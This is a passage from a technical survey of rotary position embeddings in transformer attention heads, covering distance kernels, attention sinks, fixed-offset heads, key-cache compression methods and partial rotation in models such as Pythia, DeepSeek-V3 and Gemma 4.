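θ < 2π/L.

The contribution also has to fall at first and stay below its starting value. Measure φ counterclockwise from the mean query to the mean key, between 0 and 2π. If φ is greater than π, cos(Δθ − φ) falls until Δθ = φ − π, then rises and regains its starting value at Δθ = 2φ − 2π. The context has to end before that point, so

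φ > π + Lθ/2.

For block 12 in Phi-1, φ must exceed about 239 degrees. Jonasson writes the wave as cos(φ + Δθ), which would reverse this condition. However, the printed condition and the measured angles both fit cos(Δθ − φ). In Phi-1's fastest block, for example, the longest mean keys have φ near 1 radian, so the wave peaks at the previous token.

To test the conditions, Jonasson looked at blocks with unusually long mean keys. These are the results for mean keys longer than 6:

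| Model | Blocks with long mean keys | Slow enough | Slow enough and at the required angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 634 of 12,288 | 97% | 88% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,242 of 65,536 | 95% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 640 of 13,824 | 92% | 66% |

About 30 per cent of all blocks are slow enough, and the angle condition allows roughly a third of the possible angles, so about 10 per cent of the blocks would fall in the last column by chance. The DeepSeek count overstates the evidence because 16 query heads share each rotary key and Jonasson counts the key once per head. The 640 entries represent about 40 distinct key blocks.

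Barbero and colleagues had already found that slow blocks have the longest keys. Based on the angles, one possible reason is that some of these blocks serve to lower the scores of distant tokens rather than to match content.

### Keys far from the average

In Jonasson's example, the marker at the start of the text and the first line break receive a large share of the Phi-1 head's attention at almost any distance. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. Of more than 800 keys, only these two have a positive dot product with the queries in block 12. A typical key near the query has a dot product of about −35 there. The head divides scores by 8, the square root of its dimension, so this difference alone gives a sink at least 80 times the attention weight of a typical key. Jonasson acknowledges that the method doesn't capture this difference, which is lost when the keys are averaged.

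Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, found a similar arrangement in Llama3-8B, Gemma-7B and OLMo-7B. In a typical head, the keys form a tight cluster away from the origin, and the queries form another that points in a somewhat opposing direction. Most scores are therefore negative, but softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The first token's key is unusually short, so its score is close to zero for every query and is usually the highest. Removing this key barely changes an average over thousands of keys, even though the key often receives most of the attention.

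In Llama3-8B, the sink's share of attention fell towards zero in texts longer than those used in training, as the rotation made the clusters overlap. This fits Jonasson's conditions, which keep a block's contribution below its starting value only up to the context length.

### Heads that attend at a fixed distance

One mean vector should work best for heads whose attention doesn't depend on content. Cheng and colleagues looked for heads that attend at a fixed distance in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They call these heads slash-dominant because their attention forms a diagonal line in a plot of attention weights.

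They took 500 prompts from a long-text benchmark and cut each to 6,000 tokens. For each head and offset, they averaged the attention that tokens gave to the token at that offset, leaving out the first four positions because of attention sinks. A head qualified if the average was at least 0.1, more than 60 times what evenly spread attention would give. The heads they studied attend between zero and four tokens back.

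The pattern barely depended on the text. On prompts of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, most of these heads kept more than half of their original average, and many scored higher than they did on real text.

Cheng and colleagues then collected each head's unrotated queries in one matrix and its keys in another. If all the vectors in a matrix lie along one line, one singular direction accounts for the whole matrix. In each of the three models, one direction accounted for over 90 per cent of the squared size of either the queries or the keys, averaged over the slash-dominant heads. The vectors' lengths varied by at most 12 per cent. Even if the keys are constant, a change in the query's direction can move the peak, as the queries (3, 0) and (0, 3) showed.

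W_Q and W_K themselves have much higher effective rank, so Wendler's proposed search for rank-one weights would miss these heads. Cheng and colleagues found two explanations for the nearly constant vectors in the first layer. In Gemma and Llama, the token embeddings all make a similar angle with a common axis, and the head's weights mainly use the embeddings' component along that axis. In Qwen, large query and key biases outweigh the part of the queries and keys that varies between tokens.

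To see which frequencies matter, they divided each head's 64 blocks into fast, medium and slow groups and stopped the rotation of six blocks in one group at a time. Stopping fast blocks reduced attention at the preferred offset in all three models. Medium blocks had a milder effect. Slow blocks had the least effect, which is unsurprising for offsets below five because they hardly turn over such distances. This does not necessarily conflict with the Phi-1 head, which needs a slow block to suppress distant tokens, because the experiment left most of the slow blocks rotating and a head with 64 blocks has more ways to avoid distant peaks than one with 16.

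With a threshold of 0.001, Cheng and colleagues also found heads that favour offsets between 500 and 5,000. One head in Qwen's first layer attends at several distances, including 937 tokens back. These heads also had nearly constant queries or keys and kept their patterns on random tokens. The evidence for a fixed distance is weaker, though, because the threshold is only about two to five times the weight each token would get if attention were spread evenly.

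### How training can produce such a head

Cheng and colleagues also prove that gradient descent can produce a slash-dominant head in a simplified two-layer model. Each prompt alternates inputs with their labels and ends with a new input, whose label the model must predict. To predict it, the model has to attend from each label to the input just before it in the first layer, then find earlier copies of the new input in the second.

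Every token's vector contains the same component, and the first-layer head can read only that component. All its keys are therefore identical before rotation, so only distance distinguishes them. The proof also assumes that the sum of cos(xθ) over the relevant blocks is high at x = 0 and lower and nearly constant elsewhere. Training can then raise the score at offset 1 without raising it much at other offsets. The head learns to give nearly all its attention to the previous token, and then the second layer learns to match inputs.

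The theorem shows that a shared component and suitable frequencies are sufficient. It doesn't explain why a model would read the shared component, because the first-layer head has no access to anything else.

### How much data the averages need

The average queries and keys for slash-dominant heads can be computed from little data. In the first layer, the embeddings are model weights, so one can average over the vocabulary without any text, though one must still choose how heavily to count each token. Where biases dominate, as in Qwen's first layer, much of the kernel comes directly from them. Later layers require running the model, but the results on random tokens suggest that the choice of text matters little.

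*TriAttention* (2026) describes a method that uses mean queries to decide which keys a model can discard from memory during long reasoning. Its results give some evidence on how many tokens are needed for useful averages. On competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 45.4 per cent with averages from 50,000 tokens and 45.8 per cent with averages from 960,000. Averages from a web page's HTML code worked about as well as averages from chat text. The method uses each key's own vector rather than an average, so these results apply only to mean queries.

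A stable average can still give a poor kernel. *TriAttention* also compares kernels computed from mean queries and mean keys with the actual scores in all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B. For each query, the comparison takes the correlation between predicted and actual scores at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, then averages over queries:

| Average correlation | Share of heads |
|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 53.5% |
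| Above 0.7 | 13.0% |
| Above 0.9 | 0.8% |

Yet the vectors were highly concentrated in most heads. In 84.7 per cent of heads, the length of the mean vector was more than 95 per cent of the vectors' average length. One reason for the gap may be that both correlation and softmax ignore a constant added to all scores. Over short distances, a large shared component in a slow block mostly adds such a constant. Also, even at a ratio of 95 per cent, vectors of equal length typically deviate from their mean by about 31 per cent of that length, which can be enough to determine which token gets the most attention.

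The mean is least useful for heads that match content. An induction head gives a high score to the few keys whose labels match its query, but very few token pairs match, so an average over pairs shows almost nothing of what the head does. Similarly, the mean key of Gemma's apostrophe head mostly describes ordinary tokens rather than the apostrophes and the opening marker the head attends to.

Queries can also fall into groups that cancel when averaged. If half of a head's queries are (1, 0) and half are (−1, 0), the mean query is zero and the kernel is flat, even though every query has a strong distance preference. A separate mean for each group would recover those preferences, but finding the groups takes more data than computing a single mean.

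## Averaging over offsets: compressing keys in Llama-3.1-8B

A distance kernel averages over tokens, but one can also average M(Δ) over offsets. This gives one matrix per head that scores pairs of contents regardless of the distance between them. W_QK does the same in a model without rotation, so the averaged matrix looks like a natural replacement for it in a rotary model.

### What the average keeps

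Suppose a text has N tokens and every offset from 0 to N − 1 counts equally. Only the coefficients cos(Δθ) and sin(Δθ) change with the offset, so it is enough to average those. They are the real and imaginary parts of e^(iΔθ), and the sum of these numbers is a geometric series:

(1/N) Σ e^(iΔθ) = e^(i(N−1)θ/2) × sin(Nθ/2) / (N sin(θ/2)).

The share of the block's strength that survives is

|sin(Nθ/2) / (N sin(θ/2))|.

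The exponential is a rotation by (N − 1)θ/2, the block's angle at the middle offset. So a block's average is its matrix at the middle offset, multiplied by the ratio of sines. If the ratio is negative, it adds a half turn. Du and Chen (2026) derive the same factor in *Aperture* for video models that merge several frames into one token and average the rotations of the frames' positions.

These are the values for N = 4,096 in a head of dimension 128 with base 10,000, counting blocks from 0:

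| Block | Radians per token | Turns in 4,096 tokens | Share kept | Angle at the middle offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 652 | 0.0002 | – |
| 32 | 0.01 | 6.5 | 0.05 | – |
| 45 | 0.0015 | 1.0 | 0.004 | – |
| 48 | 0.001 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 117° |
| 56 | 0.0003 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 37° |
| 63 | 0.0001 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 13.5° |

Block 45 averages to nearly zero because it completes almost exactly one turn. Only the 15 slowest blocks keep more than half their strength. Llama-3.1-8B has a base of 500,000, so its blocks turn more slowly, and at least 29 of its 64 blocks keep more than half their strength.

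Averaging over offsets therefore preserves matching that relies on slow blocks. In the idealised induction head, each query equals the key of its own label. If the query's length lies only in the 16 slowest blocks, the match score averaged over 4,096 offsets is 56 per cent of the score at offset zero. The average falls to 14 per cent of the offset-zero score if the length is spread equally over all 64 blocks.

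Previous-token heads disappear from the averaged matrix. For Wendler's hand-built previous-token head, that matrix gives every pair of tokens the same score. If a head used its fastest-rotating block to look for particular contents at the previous token, averaging would keep about a five-thousandth of that block.

Averaging over offsets can also reverse the sign of a block's score, not just shrink it. In block 48, a query and key that point the same way score 1 at offset zero but average −0.20 over the whole context. Reading only M(0) would suggest that this block raises the pair's score, although on average it slightly lowers it.

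### The choice of offsets

In a text of N tokens, offset 0 occurs N times and offset N − 1 only once. If we weight each offset by how often it occurs, block 48 keeps 0.61 of its strength and turns by 72 degrees instead of 117. If we use only the offsets 1, 2, 4, ..., 4,096, as in Bento's ρ, the fastest block keeps 0.15 of its strength instead of 0.0002, because 13 widely spaced angles don't cancel as completely as 4,096 evenly spaced ones.

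*Refinement Symmetry in Multimodal Transformers* (Du and Chen, 2026) bounds such differences. For one block, the average rotation changes by at most the block's speed times the mean distance, in tokens, that the weight has to move. Moving the weight by 500 tokens changes the slowest block's average by at most 0.06. For the fastest block, the bound reaches the largest possible change when the weight moves two tokens.

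*TriAttention* averages each key's predicted score over a set of future offsets to decide which keys a model can discard. Qwen3-8B solved 45.8 per cent of competition mathematics problems when each offset was double the previous one, but only 28.7 per cent when the offsets were evenly spaced. Doubling works better, according to the paper, because scores at short distances need denser sampling.

### Average scores are not average attention

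Averaging the matrix averages the scores before softmax, and because softmax is nonlinear, the result can differ greatly from the average attention. Suppose a token scores 5 at half of all offsets and −5 at the other half, while 99 other tokens always score 0. The token's average score is 0, which would give it 1 per cent of the attention. But it receives 60 per cent at half the offsets and almost nothing at the others, an average of 30 per cent. A fast block with large weights produces swings of this kind, so the averaged matrix can give a low score to a token that the head attends to strongly.

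*Expected Attention* (Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou, 2025) deals with part of this problem by estimating how much attention a stored key will receive from future queries. The method treats those queries as normally distributed and uses the formula for the average exponential of a normal variable, exp(mean + variance/2). Variation in the content of queries therefore raises the estimate, as it should, but variation with offset mostly doesn't, because the method first averages the rotation matrix over the next 512 positions. A block that turns by one radian per token keeps only 0.4 per cent of its strength in that average.

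The approximation still worked well for choosing which keys to keep. On Ruler, a set of long-text tests, at a length of 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 95.3 with all its keys, 94.7 after the method removed half of them, and 65.4 after it removed 90 per cent.

### Compressing keys by squared error

*SAKI-RoPE* (Zhang, 2026) averages a different quantity, the squared error of an approximate score, to make a small index of a model's stored keys. A model generating text keeps the key and value of every earlier token, and for a model with 8 billion parameters this store takes about 130 gigabytes at a million tokens. The index holds r numbers per key instead of 128. For each query, the model would use the index to estimate all the scores, then fetch the exact keys and values of only the highest-scoring tokens.

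Let P be a 128 × 128 matrix of rank r, so that r numbers are enough to store Pk. The error in the score is qᵀ(k − Pk). Let Σ_q be the average of qqᵀ over a sample of text, and Σ_k the average of kkᵀ after subtracting the mean key. If queries and keys vary independently, the average squared error at offset zero is

‖Σ_q^(1/2) (I − P) Σ_k^(1/2)‖².

The usual method, principal component analysis (PCA) of the keys, is the special case in which Σ_q is the identity. It keeps the directions in which the keys vary most, whether or not any query uses them. Suppose a key has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 1, and the query's mean squares in those coordinates are 0.1 and 9. If only one coordinate can be kept, PCA keeps the first and leaves a squared error of 1 × 9 = 9. Keeping the second instead would leave an error of 4 × 0.1 = 0.4.

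The best P has a closed form. Compute C = Σ_q^(1/2) Σ_k^(1/2), keep its r largest singular values to get C_r, and undo the weighting:

P = Σ_q^(−1/2) C_r Σ_k^(−1/2).

The error that remains is the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values. Zhang calls this method SAKI.

This method is closely related to the singular value decomposition of W_QK. If one skips subtracting the mean key, the singular values of C are those of M(0) after weighting both sides by how strongly the text uses each direction of the residual stream. *A3* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had already given this solution for attention without rotation, and *LatentLLM* (Koike-Akino, Chen and colleagues, 2025) minimised the same kind of error jointly for all the heads in a layer. Zhang claims novelty only for using the solution to find the most-attended tokens.

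### Averaging the rotated queries

At offset Δ, the score is (R(Δ)q)ᵀk. The squared error is therefore the same expression with R(Δ) Σ_q R(Δ)ᵀ in place of Σ_q. Since the expression is linear in that matrix, averaging the error over offsets only requires averaging the rotated matrix:

Σ̄_q = average over Δ of R(Δ) Σ_q R(Δ)ᵀ.

The closed form then applies unchanged. This is SAKI-RoPE, which in practice averages over 128 evenly spaced offsets.

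If the query in a fast block is always (3, 0), its rotated copies over many offsets point in every direction and average to almost zero, so an average of scores would treat the block as worthless. The matrix qqᵀ has a 9 in its first entry and zeros elsewhere, and its rotated copies average to 4.5 on both diagonal entries. These entries still sum to 9, but no direction stands out, so the index penalizes errors in every direction in the plane.

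Averaging never changes a block's total in Σ̄_q. The part that distinguishes one direction from another rotates at twice the block's speed, so averaging leaves only a fraction |sin(Nθ) / (N sin θ)| of it. For the head in the table, this fraction is 0.0002 in the fastest block and 0.96 in the slowest. Correlations between a fast and a slow block also cancel, but those between neighbouring slow blocks largely survive. Devoto and colleagues instead use R̄ Σ_q R̄ᵀ, where R̄ is the average rotation, and this removes the fast block's total as well.

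Averaging M(Δ) over offsets erases a previous-token head, but the head still affects the index. The index keeps the parts of the key that the head uses in its fast blocks, and the model then applies the exact rotation for each offset.

Tenison, Alabdulkareem and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, prove that selecting head coordinates before the rotation gives the same result as selecting them afterwards only if one keeps whole frequency blocks. P mixes coordinates from different blocks, so Zhang rebuilds all 128 coordinates from the r stored numbers before rotating. This takes about 128r multiplications per key, whereas comparing the stored numbers directly would take r. Zhang's timings describe the direct comparison and appear to leave out the rebuilding. Tenison and colleagues calculate that two earlier methods that rebuild keys need about 11 and 22 times the arithmetic of ordinary attention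 for each new token, with half the cache retained. Their own method keeps whole blocks and ranks them by the combined squared length of queries and keys, which rotation doesn't change. For rotary models, Wong and colleagues also drop whole blocks.

### Recall in four models

Zhang tested the indexes on 4,096 tokens of literary text. For each of the last 512 queries, recall is the share of the 64 tokens with the highest true scores that the index also places in its top 64. These are the medians over all heads at rank 32:

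| Model | Singular vectors of the weights | PCA of the keys | SAKI (offset zero) | SAKI-RoPE (averaged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.366 | 0.748 | 0.799 | 0.861 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | not reported | 0.786 | 0.850 | 0.887 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 0.818 | 0.841 | 0.893 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | not reported | 0.760 | 0.797 | 0.869 |

SAKI beat PCA in 68 to 89 per cent of heads, depending on the model, and SAKI-RoPE beat PCA in every head of all four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, SAKI-RoPE needed about 9 numbers per key to match PCA with 32. It also beat a version of SAKI that Zhang trained further on the head's true rotated scores; that version reached 0.835.

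The errors at different distances show why. In a text of about 32,000 tokens, Zhang measured the squared error relative to the mean squared score in 72 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. SAKI's error was 0.0008 for keys less than 16 tokens away and 0.0050 for keys more than 16,000 tokens away, while PCA's stayed between 0.0025 and 0.0032. SAKI, which is fitted at offset zero, was therefore more accurate than PCA for nearby keys but less accurate for distant ones, even though PCA ignores the queries. PCA's error is steady because rotation leaves the identity matrix in its formula unchanged. SAKI-RoPE's error stayed between 0.0009 and 0.0013 at every distance.

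The results also depend on depth. In the first eight layers of Llama-3.1-8B, SAKI only tied with PCA, while SAKI-RoPE led PCA by 0.077. Barbero and colleagues found that early layers in Gemma 7B rely on fast blocks. If Llama's do too, that would explain the gap, but Zhang doesn't break the results down by frequency.

A uniform average suits this test unusually well because the queries come from the end of the text, where each has keys at nearly every distance up to 4,096. A test on queries throughout the text would include more short distances.

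### Weight geometry against activation statistics

The largest gap in the table is between singular vectors of the weights alone, which found about a third of the most-attended tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, and PCA, which found three quarters. PCA uses how the keys vary in real text but no information about the queries. A subspace built from the eigenvectors of W_QK did worse than either, at 0.319. In a typical head, it takes 106 of the 128 singular directions to capture 99 per cent of the matrix's squared size, so keeping only 32 discards a good deal that the head may use.

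Wong and colleagues found a similar gap in MPT-7B, which has no rotation. They compared their method with CLOVER, which is equivalent for queries and keys except that it ignores activations. When each method compressed the model's attention by 20 per cent, perplexity on WikiText-2 was 8.05 with activation statistics and 77.78 without. So rotation can't fully explain why compression based on weights alone does poorly.

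How much of it is due to rotation in Llama-3.1-8B is unclear. One could compute Σ_q and Σ_k from the weights alone, by assuming that the residual stream varies equally in all directions, and then average over offsets as before. This would separate the effects of the weight-only method's two possible faults, using the wrong offset and ignoring the text, but Zhang does not report it.

Statistics help a great deal even when they come from a different kind of text. On non-fiction, SAKI had a recall of 0.810 with statistics from non-fiction, 0.759 with statistics from literature and 0.725 with statistics from computer code. All three are about twice the recall obtained on literature with the weights alone.

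Another of Zhang's checks shows how an analysis at offset zero can look better than it is. The closed form predicts how much of the squared error each head's index will remove. Across the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, its predictions had a correlation of 0.997 with the measured values. But both refer to scores before rotation, and the index's recall was still 0.06 lower than that of the version that accounted for rotation.

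These experiments test compression. The index's 32 directions can preserve the scores without any of them representing a feature, and Zhang doesn't examine what they represent. The measure also counts all 64 tokens equally, though in a previous-token head nearly all the attention may go to one of them, leaving the other 63 with little effect on the output.

At 32,000 tokens, with statistics from the whole text, SAKI included the attention sink at the first token in only 34 per cent of the cases where it belonged in the top 128, yet recall of the top 128 was 0.791. Missing the sink hardly lowers recall, because it is only one token in 128, but it badly damages the model's predictions. With statistics from 4,096 tokens, perplexity fell from 64.3 to 10.11 when Zhang forced the index to include the first four tokens. SAKI-RoPE kept the sink in 99 per cent of cases without being forced.

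Once the first four tokens were always included, the model no longer predicted better with SAKI-RoPE than with SAKI. With statistics from 512 tokens, SAKI-RoPE had higher recall of the top 128 (0.802, versus 0.712 for SAKI), but its perplexity was also slightly higher (10.14, versus 10.07).

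## Heads that rotate only part of their coordinates: Pythia and DeepSeek-V2

Averaging over offsets gives a single matrix per head but discards whatever depends on distance. Some models rotate only some of each head's coordinates. The unrotated coordinates contribute to the score through one matrix that is the same at every offset, so researchers can read it without averaging, using the methods they apply to W_QK in models without rotation.

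### Pythia: 48 fixed coordinates and eight blocks

Pythia rotates a quarter of each head's coordinates. In Pythia-410m, a head has 64 coordinates, so 48 stay fixed and 16 form eight frequency blocks. Let F be the product of the 48 fixed rows of W_Q, transposed, with the matching rows of W_K. Then

M(Δ) = F + Σ over 8 blocks of cos(Δθ)(acᵀ + beᵀ) + sin(Δθ)(aeᵀ − bcᵀ).

F has rank at most 48. W_QK also includes the eight cosine parts, so computing only F, the part that holds at every distance, requires leaving out the rotating rows before multiplying.

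The usual frequency formula, applied to 16 coordinates with base 10,000, gives angles of 1, 0.32, 0.1 and so on down to 0.0003 radians per token. Pythia therefore has fast and slow blocks, but only a few of each. To see how much this helps M(0), take the idealised induction head again, in which the key formed from a token's label equals the query formed from the token itself. If the query's length is spread equally over all 64 coordinates, these are the match scores relative to offset zero:

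| Offset | 16 of 64 coordinates rotate | All 64 rotate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.28 |

The first head's score can't fall below half its starting value, even if all eight blocks are half a turn away from a match. Results from Pythia may therefore make rotary heads look more readable than they are in models such as Llama and Mistral, which rotate all coordinates. Examples include Li's composition scores for head 5.2 and the ACC++ circuits for Pythia-160M.

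The rotating quarter can still determine what a head does. Head 5.2 has only eight rotating blocks, yet removing their sine parts was enough to disrupt Pythia-410m's predictions on repeated text. Barbero and colleagues proved that an unrotated head can't attend to the previous token on its own, so a previous-token head in the first layer must rely on its rotating blocks. In later layers, the fixed coordinates may also carry information about position from earlier heads.

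### Why DeepSeek-V2 separates the rotary part

The engineers of DeepSeek-V2, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in May 2024, needed one query-key matrix per head for a different reason. They wanted to save memory. For each token y, the model stores one short latent vector, c = W_D y, and every head can compute its key from it as W_U c. Without rotation, the score is

qᵀ(W_U c) = (W_Uᵀq)ᵀc.

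So the model can multiply the query by W_Uᵀ once and compare the result with the stored latents, without rebuilding any keys. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) describes this merging of W_Uᵀ into the query as the first step of generating a token.

With rotation, the score becomes qᵀ R(−Δ) W_U c. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) explains that the rotation sits between the two weight matrices that have to be merged, and that it differs from token to token, so the model would have to redo the multiplication for every stored token. The same obstacle prevents a researcher from replacing W_Q and W_K with one matrix.

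DeepSeek's solution was to split each head in two. The keys computed from the latent don't rotate. A second, smaller key, W_R y, comes straight from the residual stream, and the model rotates it. All the heads in a layer share this second key, but each head has its own rotary query. If q_C and q_R are the two parts of the query before rotation, the score is

(W_Uᵀq_C)ᵀc + q_Rᵀ R(−Δ) W_R y.

The first term merges as before. In the second, the two rotations combine into one that depends only on the offset.

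DeepSeek-V3 keeps this design, and DeepSeek (2024) gives its dimensions. Each layer has 128 heads, and each head has 128 unrotated coordinates and 64 rotary ones, so the model divides scores by the square root of 128 + 64 = 192. The rotary coordinates form 32 blocks. The latent has 512 numbers. Rebuilding one unrotated key from it takes 512 × 128 = 65,536 multiplications per head, while comparing the merged query with the latent takes 512. The model stores 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token in each layer. Ordinary keys and values for 128 heads would take 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768, about 57 times as many.

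*Grouped Value Attention* (2026) uses the same split in a design that rebuilds keys from stored values. Again, only the unrotated term can absorb the key weights. The rotary key needs its own projection because a learned matrix between the two rotations would prevent them from combining.

### Reading the unrotated part

For a head in DeepSeek-V3, the fixed matrix in latent coordinates is the product of the head's unrotated query weights and W_U. It has 512 columns and, because the model also compresses queries, 1,536 rows. Its rank is at most 128. All 128 heads in a layer compute their keys from shared projections of the residual stream, so their unrotated keys together read at most 512 of the stream's 7,168 dimensions, and their rotary keys all read the same 64.

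When DeepSeek extended the model's context from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, it applied YaRN only to the rotary part. Changing the frequencies therefore did not alter the fixed matrix, though the extra training may have.

DeepSeek-V3 normalises each latent, dividing it by a measure of its length, before computing queries and keys from it. Normalising the query latent rescales all of a query's scores by the same factor, but normalising the key latent rescales only the unrotated term, because the rotary key is not computed from the latent. The balance between the rotated and unrotated terms therefore varies from key to key, and the weights alone don't determine it.

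A larger difficulty is that softmax acts on the sum of the two terms. Suppose a distant token scores 6 on the unrotated term and −4 on the rotary term, while the previous token scores 0 and 3. The distant token scores far higher under the fixed matrix alone, but the totals are 2 and 3, so the previous token gets 2.7 times as much attention. The rotary term also isn't a simple distance penalty, because it depends on the tokens' content as well as the distance between them.

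The absolute value of a token's rotary score is at most the sum, over blocks, of the query's length times the key's length in that block. If two tokens' unrotated terms differ by more than the sum of these bounds on their rotary scores, the fixed matrix alone determines which token gets more attention, wherever they are.

*Tucker Attention* (2026) calls the unrotated coordinates purely semantic. This is accurate in that their contribution to the score doesn't depend explicitly on position, but by the later layers, the stream vectors they are computed from can contain positional information. A large entry in the fixed matrix may therefore match positions rather than meanings.

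Zhang used the weights of the smaller DeepSeek-V2-Lite to measure how far each head's query-key matrix is from normal, where a normal matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. On a scale from 0 (normal) to 1 (as far from normal as possible), the median head scored 0.948, against 0.975 to 0.984 in four fully rotary models. Zhang attributes the difference to the compressed latent, but the shape of the heads explains part of it. By the standard formula, random weights would score about 0.976 with V2-Lite's 192 coordinates and stream width of 2,048, and 0.992 with Llama-3.1-8B's 128 coordinates and stream width of 4,096. Zhang also computed each head's matrix from all 192 coordinates, which mixes the fixed matrix with the rotary part at offset zero.

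### Stopping the slowest blocks

DeepSeek separated the rotated and unrotated coordinates to save memory. Barbero and colleagues proposed leaving some coordinates unrotated because of how Gemma 7B uses its slow blocks. If those blocks mainly match content, rotating them interferes more with the matching as the distance between tokens grows. Their method, p-RoPE, rotates the fastest fraction p of the blocks at their usual speeds and leaves the rest unrotated.

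p-RoPE stops rotating the slow blocks, whereas Pythia's scheme recomputes the frequencies for the smaller number of rotating coordinates and so keeps some slow blocks. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), a study of small bilingual models, also recomputes the frequencies when it rotates half of each head.

Barbero and colleagues trained models with the Gemma 2B design from scratch for 10,000 steps on texts of 8,192 tokens, once on Wikipedia and once on FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers. These are the perplexities on held-out text:

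| What rotates | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| Fastest quarter of the blocks | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| Slowest three quarters | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Three quarters, in Pythia's way | 4.454 | 6.456 |
| Fastest three quarters | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Everything, base 10,000 | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| Everything, base 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |

Removing all rotation clearly makes the model worse. Stopping the slowest quarter of the blocks does not, and this is the result that matters for reading weights, because it means a model can have a fixed matrix without performing worse. The evidence that stopping these blocks improves the model is weak. The gain over full rotation is about 0.5 per cent on Wikipedia and 0.01 per cent on FlanV2, with one value reported for each setting. Barbero and colleagues expected the main benefit in texts longer than 8,000 tokens, but lacked the resources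 to test this.

Slow blocks aren't always insensitive to position, either. In Gemma 7B, p-RoPE with p = 0.75 would stop rotating the slowest 32 blocks, including those whose rotation Shi and colleagues found to matter most. They conclude that neither a block's speed nor the length of its queries and keys shows whether its rotation matters. The perplexities suggest that a model trained without those rotations learns to perform the same functions in other ways.

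### Learned frequencies

A model can learn how fast to rotate each block, so designers don't have to choose which blocks to leave unrotated. *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each block's frequency by a learned factor shared by all layers and heads. With 64 coordinates per head, this adds 32 parameters to the whole model. Training starts from the standard frequencies.

They trained models with between 52 million and 2.5 billion parameters on 2,048-token texts. The fastest blocks stayed close to their original speeds, the middle ones slowed down, and the slowest nearly stopped. This pattern was much the same across model sizes and random seeds. With longer training texts, only blocks that started out even slower nearly stopped. Training therefore produced something like p-RoPE, although no one had set p.

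The models also developed one block whose strong, almost purely positional effect lowers a token's score as its distance grows. This block completes a turn in about 2.2 times the training length, so it covers a little less than half a turn within a text. A wave that starts at its peak falls throughout that range. This matches Jonasson's conditions for a rotary offset feature. Models with standard frequencies spread the same effect over several blocks.

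At 2.5 billion parameters, a model with standard frequencies needed 3.4 per cent more computation to reach the same loss as one with learned frequencies. At 217 million, learning the frequencies reduced perplexity from 18.24 to 18.13, and across three seeds every run with learned frequencies beat every run without them. A new model trained with the final learned frequencies, held constant, achieved 64 per cent of the improvement, while p-RoPE with p = 0.75 achieved 10 per cent.

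*AdaRoPE* gives each head its own frequencies and a learned factor that sharpens or flattens the head's attention as the text gets longer. In four designs with up to 2.7 billion parameters, it had the best average accuracy on seven standard tests, ahead of full, partial and no rotation. Deeper layers tended to learn slower rotation. Karypis and colleagues also tried separate frequencies for layers and heads, but found that sharing them worked best. The two results aren't directly comparable, because *AdaRoPE* also changes how attention is scaled.

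Learned frequencies don't change the formula for M(Δ), but a researcher has to take the angles from the trained model. Under *AdaRoPE*, block 5 may rotate at different speeds in different heads, so comparing heads by block number no longer makes sense.

### Partial rotation in current open-weight models

Some of the leading models with downloadable weights use partial rotation. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes p-RoPE with p = 0.25 in the layers that attend to the whole text, and full rotation in the layers that attend only to nearby tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* reports rotating only 64 coordinates per head. Both models appear in Google DeepMind's June 2026 list of leading open models, ranked by human preference.

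*Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) gives the dimensions of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which has 10 global layers and 50 local ones:

| Model | Coordinates per head | Rotating | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 64 | 16 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 192 | 64 | 128 |
| Gemma 4 31B, global layers | 512 | 128 | 384 |
| Gemma 4 31B, local layers | 256 | 256 | 0 |

In the Gemma 2B test, rotating only a quarter of the blocks gave worse perplexity than rotating all of them. Partial rotation probably works in Gemma 4 because its 50 local layers still rotate every block. Those layers attend to tokens at most 1,024 positions back, so reading their weights takes far fewer matrices than the full context would require.

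In the global layers, the rotating and unrotated parts are unusually easy to separate. These layers use a base of 1,000,000, and if they follow Barbero and colleagues' published code, the slowest rotating block completes a turn in about 190 tokens. Over 32,000 tokens, the rotating blocks therefore average out almost completely, so the average of M(Δ) is nearly equal to F. In Pythia, the slowest block turns by only 0.65 radians in 2,048 tokens, so averaging does not remove it.

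Partial rotation also saves memory in the larger Gemma 4 models, because their global layers use the same vectors as keys and values. Rotation applies only to the keys, so the model needs two versions of the 128 rotating coordinates but only one of the other 384. It therefore stores 640 numbers per key head and token instead of 1,024, the 37.5 per cent saving that Google DeepMind reports. Sharing the vectors also ties W_OV to W_QK, since a head copies from a token the same content that it matches.

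Other models leave out rotation in whole layers. Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, mixes such layers with rotary ones. In a layer without rotation, W_QK alone gives the match between two stream vectors at any distance. The first row of the perplexity table suggests why designers don't leave rotation out of every layer.

### Query-key normalisation

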